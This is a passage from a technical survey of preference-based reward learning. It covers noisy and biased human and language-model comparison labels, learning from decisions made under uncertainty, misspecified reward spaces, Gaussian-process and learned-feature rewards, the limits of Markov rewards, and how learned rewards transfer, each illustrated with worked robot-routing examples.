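They tested only demonstrations, where the robot has to infer which alternatives the person considered. A comparison query largely removes this problem because the alternatives are the two trajectories the program showed. However, the user may not notice everything in them, and a user who dislikes both still has to pick one.

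The softmax model can also mispredict choices from longer lists of options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) considers someone who can go around an obstacle on the left or on the right and likes both routes equally. The model predicts that half of such people go left, but only a quarter do if the right side gains two more routes nearly identical to the existing one. In an online study, a model that gives less weight to options that resemble many others fitted people's choices better. When there are only two trajectories, each resembles the other equally, so this model gives the same probabilities as softmax. The early methods that use pairs therefore avoid the problem.

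### Inconsistent and biased labels since 2025

Comparisons are now a common way to train and evaluate language models, and recent studies have examined the people and programs that supply them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. It counts two ratings as inconsistent if the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to similar prompts. The typical rater was routinely inconsistent in this way, so removing a few careless people would not have produced a reliable oracle. However, some of these gaps in scores may reflect real differences between the prompts.

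A language model can also serve as an inexpensive oracle, but *TrustJudge* (2025) defines two kinds of inconsistency in such judges. A judge may score text A higher than text B but prefer B in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function fits such a cycle, so a program that treats the answers as exact would have an empty feasible set. Because scores and comparisons can conflict, bound queries and comparison queries put to the same judge could lead to different rewards.

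Language models also have systematic biases. They may prefer whichever text comes first, and according to *DIAL* (2026), how much the order matters depends on the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Some overrate their own writing and others underrate it. *UDA* (2025) compared several models as judges on the Arena Hard benchmark and found biases from −38% to +90%. Asking the same judge more questions will not average these errors out, because they are neither random nor independent.

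A program can measure and correct the effect of order by showing each pair both ways round. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to identify other biases. If a judge favours long answers, for example, its verdicts can't reveal whether length is a bias or part of what makes an answer good. A statistical model meant to remove the bias relies on what its designer assumed beforehand. The user who answers as if t were 0.5 poses the same problem, and in both cases the program needs outside evidence, such as a second judge known to be free of the bias.

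*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most of a judge's measured inconsistency often comes from the comparisons that matter least for ranking the options. This fits the softmax model, in which the oracle makes most of its mistakes when comparing options of similar merit. But a program that chooses questions whose answers it can't predict may seek out these close pairs, and would then get less reliable answers than a program that compares options chosen at random.

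### Uncertain decisions can reveal more

The gamble in Knox and colleagues' example is one case of a more general result. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions made under uncertainty about the facts, rather than about what the person wants, can reveal preferences that decisions made under certainty do not.

Suppose a warehouse operator decides each day whether to send a robot on a detour because people may be working in the corridor. Let c be the loss from an unnecessary detour and 1 − c the loss from disturbing someone. If q is the probability that the corridor is occupied, the expected loss is (1−q)·c for the detour and q·(1−c) for the direct route, so the detour is better when q exceeds c. An operator who starts ordering detours at q = 0.3 therefore has c = 0.3, which makes disturbing someone 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3,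 times as bad as an unnecessary detour. An operator who always knows whether the corridor is occupied would order a detour exactly when it is, whatever the value of c, so nobody could learn c from those decisions, however many they observed.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions. Here p measures how often the person faces a probability close to c. If all values of q are equally common, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the person rarely faces close calls, p is small and the observer needs many more.

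The result assumes that the person makes separate yes-or-no decisions, none of which affects the next. It also assumes that the observer knows how likely each situation is, and how likely each outcome is given what the person saw. Finally, it assumes that the person minimises expected cost, which real people often fail to do when they misjudge probabilities.

However, the person doesn't have to use all the available information. A doctor in a hurry may use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a possible heart attack. If the observer knows this, and the doctor makes the best use of those two measurements, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs a further technical condition. So an observer can sometimes recover the true preferences of someone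 who is systematically wrong, if the observer has a good enough model of how they go wrong.

Laidlaw and Russell study observed behaviour, but a bound query posed as a gamble is also a decision under uncertainty, and the program can choose the gamble's probability. If every answer is correct, four questions that each halve the range can find c to within 0.05, whereas observation takes 74 decisions. But Laidlaw and Russell give a reason to prefer observing real decisions. People may decide differently when someone describes a risk to them than when they face it at work.

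## What the methods assumed about the space of rewards

The oracle's answers only help a program choose among the reward functions it already considers possible. If the user's true reward isn't one of them, the program can learn the wrong behaviour even if the oracle never errs. The early methods used three main kinds of reward space.

| Space | Unknown numbers | What it can't represent |
|---|---|---|
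| One value per state-action pair, within known bounds | 900 in the computing centre | Anything that depends on earlier events or that the state leaves out |
| A sum of functions of separate attributes | 24 in the computing centre, 12 in the assistive-technology task | Attributes that matter more or less in combination |
| Linear weights on hand-chosen features | 5 in Sadigh's driving simulation | Features that nobody chose, and nonlinear effects of the chosen ones |

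The space with one value per pair is the largest, but it needs many more questions, and the number of nondominated policies grows steeply with the number of unknowns. It also relies on correct bounds. Suppose the designer assumes that the reward for blocking a corridor is between −30 and 0, when it is really −50. The user truthfully answers no when asked whether it is at least −15, then −22.5, then −26.25. The interval shrinks towards −30 without a contradiction, though a designer might notice that every answer is no.

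According to Boutilier's slides, a person's utility is additive, meaning a sum of terms with one for each attribute, if and only if they are indifferent between any two lotteries that give each value of each attribute the same probability. Suppose a robot may block a corridor and may make a loud noise. One lottery gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither. The other gives a 50% chance of only the blockage and a 50% chance of only the noise. Each nuisance has a 50% probability in both lotteries, so a user with additive preferences is indifferent. A user who finds the combination unbearable prefers the second lottery, and no sum of separate penalties can represent that preference.

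A designer can handle such cases by adding up functions that each depend on a small group of attributes, where the groups may overlap. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, developed queries for this larger space and used its structure to keep minimax regret computable. A function of blockage and noise together could represent the preferences of the user in the example, if the designer knew to group those two attributes.

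Linear weights are the most restrictive assumption. A linear function of speed is highest at the top or bottom speed, so it can't represent a preference for a moderate speed. The designer can use the squared distance from the ideal speed as a feature, but then has to know the ideal speed in advance.

All three spaces also depend on the program's model of the world. Suppose route B takes 6 units of time, but the robot's map lists it as 4. For a user with t = 0.6, the robot calculates a cost of 4 for B and chooses it over A, which has a cost of 4.4. The true cost of B is 5.2, so the user ends up 0.8 worse off than with A, even if the robot has learned t exactly.

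The program also needs a planner, an algorithm that finds good behaviour for a given reward. Regan and Boutilier solve MDPs, and Wilde and colleagues' maximum-regret method computes the best path for every sampled set of weights. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, regard the need for a planner as a practical obstacle, because an efficient one may not exist. The methods also assume that the user's preferences stay fixed while the user answers questions, an assumption Basu had already challenged.

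### Truthful answers in the wrong space

Suppose route B passes a laboratory whose instruments are sensitive to vibration, which adds 3 to the route's cost for the user. The robot's model leaves this out because it includes only time and intrusion. With t = 0.5, the true costs of A, B and C are 5, 7 and 5, but the model gives 5, 4 and 5.

The user truthfully says that A is better than B, which in the robot's model means that 8 − 6t is at most 4, so t is at least 2/3. The user also truthfully says that C is better than B, which means that 2 + 6t is at most 4, so t is at most 1/3. No value of t satisfies both conditions, so the feasible reward set is empty.

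An empty set shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a mistaken answer, a change of mind or a missing feature. The four participants in Wilde and colleagues' 2019 study whose answers fitted no set of weights may have made no mistakes. But the robot may stop before the set becomes empty. After hearing that A is better than B, it finds that A is best for every remaining t and stops. Here A happens to be a good choice, since it is as good as C and better than B.

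Bound queries do worse. The robot asks whether t is at least 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and the user truthfully answers yes, no and no. Route B is the best route in the model for every t between 0.5 and 0.625, so the robot calculates a minimax regret of zero and takes B. The user loses 2. More questions would bring the robot closer to the correct value of t, 0.5, but it would still take the worst route.

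A Bayesian program never rules out every reward function, because it gives each answer a nonzero probability under all of them. Suppose t is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the program uses the softmax model. The two comparisons change these probabilities as follows.

| t | Probability of "A, not B" | Probability of "C, not B" | Probability of t after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
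| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The most probable value of t is 0.5, and at that value the model recommends B, the route the user has just rejected twice. The program treats both answers as moderate mistakes because the other values of t would make one of them a large mistake. If the user gives the same two answers five times, the probability of t = 0.5 rises to 0.91. A program that also learns how consistent the user is, as Sadigh's does, would infer that the user answers almost at random.

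The fixed-accuracy model gives a different result. With an accuracy of 0.85, the regions of A and C each have a probability of 0.46 after the two answers, and B's region has 0.08. A program that picks the most probable region chooses A or C, and so gets a best route. But Wilde and colleagues' 2020 method returns the path that is optimal for the average weights. The average here is t = 0.5, so the method would return B.

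A separate reward for each state-action pair could account for the laboratory, because driving past it would have its own reward. This approach would fail if the vibration mattered only during experiments and the state didn't record when those took place.

### Gaussian-process rewards

One way to enlarge the space is to keep the features and drop the linear formula. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. It assumes that trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards. In the standard version, the correlation between the rewards of two trajectories before any answers is

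exp(−θ·d²),

where d is the distance between their features and θ determines how quickly the correlation falls. With θ = 0.05, it is 0.37 between A and B, 0.37 between B and C, and only 0.03 between A and C. The program can therefore give B a low reward and both A and C high ones, which fits the two answers that no value of t could explain.

After each answer, the program approximates its updated distribution with a new Gaussian process. It then asks the question with the highest information gain.

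In driving and ball-tossing simulations, Bıyık and colleagues drew the true reward from either linear or quadratic functions of the features. The linear model learned faster when the true reward was linear, though the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned better, and the linear model's accuracy varied greatly from run to run.

In another experiment, 10 people taught a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot learned each reward model from 15 comparisons. The models used two features, the speed and angle of the shot, and had no information about the targets. A linear reward is always highest near the corners of the range of possible shots, so a robot using the linear model could never aim at the targets in the middle.

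| Method | Correct predictions of other answers | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. Random questions in the larger reward space led to better shots than informative questions in the smaller one, which suggests that a suitable reward space can matter more than well-chosen questions. However, the researchers designed this task to show the limits of linear rewards, and each person answered only five test questions.

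A Gaussian process doesn't supply the missing feature in the laboratory example. It associates the extra penalty with a time of 4 and an intrusion of 4, so the robot would also avoid a harmless route with those measurements. If two routes had the same time and intrusion but only one passed the laboratory, the program would have to give them the same reward. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to design the features, and that their method requires heavy computation when there are many.

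### Learned features

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues tried to learn features the designer had left out. They kept four hand-coded driving features (lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car) and added a fifth, the output of a small neural network. They trained the network and the feature weights together to predict people's choices.

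Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each, which they chose using only the hand-coded features. They trained the network on 70 of the answers and used the other 30 to select the best 5 of 40 training runs. The drivers then all answered the same 75 test questions. The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

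The learned feature also changed the recommended driving. The best trajectories were almost identical for all but one driver with the hand-coded features alone, much as in Sadigh's study, but differed from person to person with the learned feature. All but one of these more varied trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions. Katz and colleagues took this as evidence of better personalisation, but didn't ask the drivers whether they liked the results.

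A learned feature can only distinguish situations that differ in its input measurements. The network received the distance to the other car but not its direction, so it gave the same value to positions just ahead of that car and just behind it. When Katz and colleagues added a measurement that distinguished the two, the network's output for one driver showed a preference for being in front. Likewise, a network could learn to avoid the laboratory only if its inputs included the robot's location. It would also need far more answers than the two that revealed the problem.

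### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even the largest of the three spaces contains only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action and not on what happened before. Suppose a robot drives through two corridors in a row, and the user wants it to keep to the same side in both so that people can predict where it will go. Let x be the reward for its side in the first corridor and y the discounted reward for its side in the second. The four policies have these values:

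- left, left: x(left) + y(left)
- right, right: x(right) + y(right)
- left, right: x(left) + y(right)
- right, left: x(right) + y(left)

The first two values have the same sum as the last two, so the consistent policies can't both be better than both of the mixed ones. If the user truthfully prefers "left, left" to "left, right", y(left) must be greater than y(right), but if they also prefer "right, right" to "right, left", y(right) must be greater than y(left). These inequalities contradict each other, so the feasible reward set is again empty, even though every state-action pair has its own reward.

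Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward function can express some tasks. They show this for tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that take a finite environment and a task and either find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists.

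To see how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and such sets became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. These results don't show how often the problem affects tasks people care about, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random.

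In the corridor example, the designer can add to the state which side of the first corridor the robot kept to. The reward in the second corridor can then depend on that side. But the designer has to know which past events matter. A reward that could depend on the entire history would need a separate value for every possible history, and the number of histories multiplies with every step.

### What answers can identify

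Even if the space contains the true reward, the user's answers may not be enough to identify it. Error-free comparisons show only how the user ranks the trajectories. With linear rewards, they don't determine the scale of the weights. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, every function that ranks the trajectories in the same order fits the answers equally well. For example, rewards of −1, −2 and −3 for three routes give the same answers as −1, −2 and −100, but risking the worst route is much worse under the second set.

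Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward also leaves the answers unchanged, so Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward of one arbitrary point at zero. Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the answers. If each step has a reward of −1, a three-step trip has a higher total reward than a five-step trip. If the designer adds 2 to every step, the totals become 3 and 5, and the longer trip has the higher reward. The answers are sure to stay the same only if all the trajectories have the same length. In an MDP that never ends, the constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

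The parts of an additive reward are ambiguous too, because a utility can be split into a sum in more than one way (textbook section *Factored Utility*). In the assistive-technology task, for example, adding 1 to every value of the progress part and subtracting 1 from every value of the delay part leaves the total reward unchanged. A designer can remove this ambiguity by fixing the worst value of each part at zero and including one overall constant.

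Other changes are harder to recognise. Abel and colleagues mention potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell developed in 1999 by studying which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy the same. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. If the final state has zero potential, the total reward changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every trajectory from that state.

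The earlier example of the robot in the doorway shows how different the rewards can look. The robot gets 0 in the doorway and 10 at the charging station, and γ is 0.9. If the charging station has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for moving from the doorway to the station becomes 0 + 0.9·10 = 9, and the reward at the station becomes 10 − 10 = 0. Being in the doorway is worth 9 in both cases. Comparisons of complete trips from the same starting point can't distinguish these reward functions, however many the user answers. A bound query can, because it concerns the immediate reward in one place. Comparisons of short clips can also work if the clips end in states with different potentials.

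A program that only needs a good policy for one environment can ignore this ambiguity, and equivalence regions and minimax regret both rely on that fact. The ambiguity matters to a designer who wants to know what the user values or to use the reward function in another environment.

### Rewards that part in a new environment

Suppose the program has learned the second reward function in the doorway example, which gives 9 for going through the door and nothing for reaching the charging station. In the first building, this function leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. In a new building, the door leads to an empty storeroom and the charging station is down the corridor. The robot would go down the corridor under the true reward, but it goes into the storeroom under the learned one.

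A missing feature can have the same effect. After the user near the laboratory preferred A to B, the robot concluded that t was at least 2/3 and took A, which was as good as any other route. In a second building, the routes have the same times and intrusions but there is no laboratory, so the user's true costs are now 5, 4 and 5. The robot still takes A, which is 1 worse for the user than B, because it mistook the user's concern about the instruments for impatience.

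Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. Their algorithms can search for a common reward function if the designer knows the environments in advance and the environments share the same states and actions. Otherwise, the designer may need to question the user again after the robot moves to a new environment.

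### Choosing questions for the later task

Ellis and colleagues choose questions according to how the reward function will be used. The designer supplies a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree for that purpose. The program then picks the question that maximizes the expected agreement between two reward functions drawn at random from its updated distribution. Information gain is a special case, in which f measures only how much probability the program gives to a set of weights.

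Calculating this directly would require a new sample of weights for every possible answer to every possible question. Ellis and colleagues simplify it to

Σ E[p(q|w)·p(q|w′)·f(w,w′)] / E[p(q|w)],

summing over the possible answers q, where w and w′ are independent draws from the current distribution. The program can therefore use one sample to score all the questions.

Suppose t is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, and f is 1 if two reward functions have the same best route and 0 otherwise. Route A is best in both cases, so every question scores 1 and none is better than asking nothing. Now suppose the designer expects a new door to open up the earlier route with a time of 1 and an intrusion of 13. A is then best for t = 0.7, and that route is best for t = 0.9. Asking for a comparison of A with B raises the expected agreement from 0.50 to 0.54, so the question is now worth asking even though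 it concerns only the old routes.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers, and another measures whether they rank trajectories alike. The third uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the optimal policy. They compared these with ordinary information gain in three tasks where the program asked its questions in one setting and used the reward in another:

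- In an artificial task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the program had to learn where to hold the spoon. It asked about one model of robot arm and used the reward on another.
- In a language task, it learned a measure of writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum.

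Ellis and colleagues report that the new method learned rewards that transferred better in all three tasks, by up to 85%. They left EPIC out of the artificial and language tasks, which lacked the step-by-step data it needs. In the language task, the version that predicts answers eventually did better than the ranking version even on the ranking measure, so choosing f to match the final goal doesn't always give the best result.

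Ellis and colleagues used real comments but, instead of asking people for their preferences, generated preferences from 50 random sets of weights on features such as sentiment and readability. About 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward, which always belonged to the space the program was searching. The experiments therefore show that the method can avoid wasteful questions when that space contains the true reward.

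When the space is wrong, the method has no such advantage, because it assumes that some reward function in the space predicts the user's answers about as well as the true one. In the laboratory example, a user who follows the softmax model prefers A to B 88% of the time, and C to B equally often. With t = 0.5, the robot's model predicts 27% for both, and any other value of t makes at least one prediction worse.
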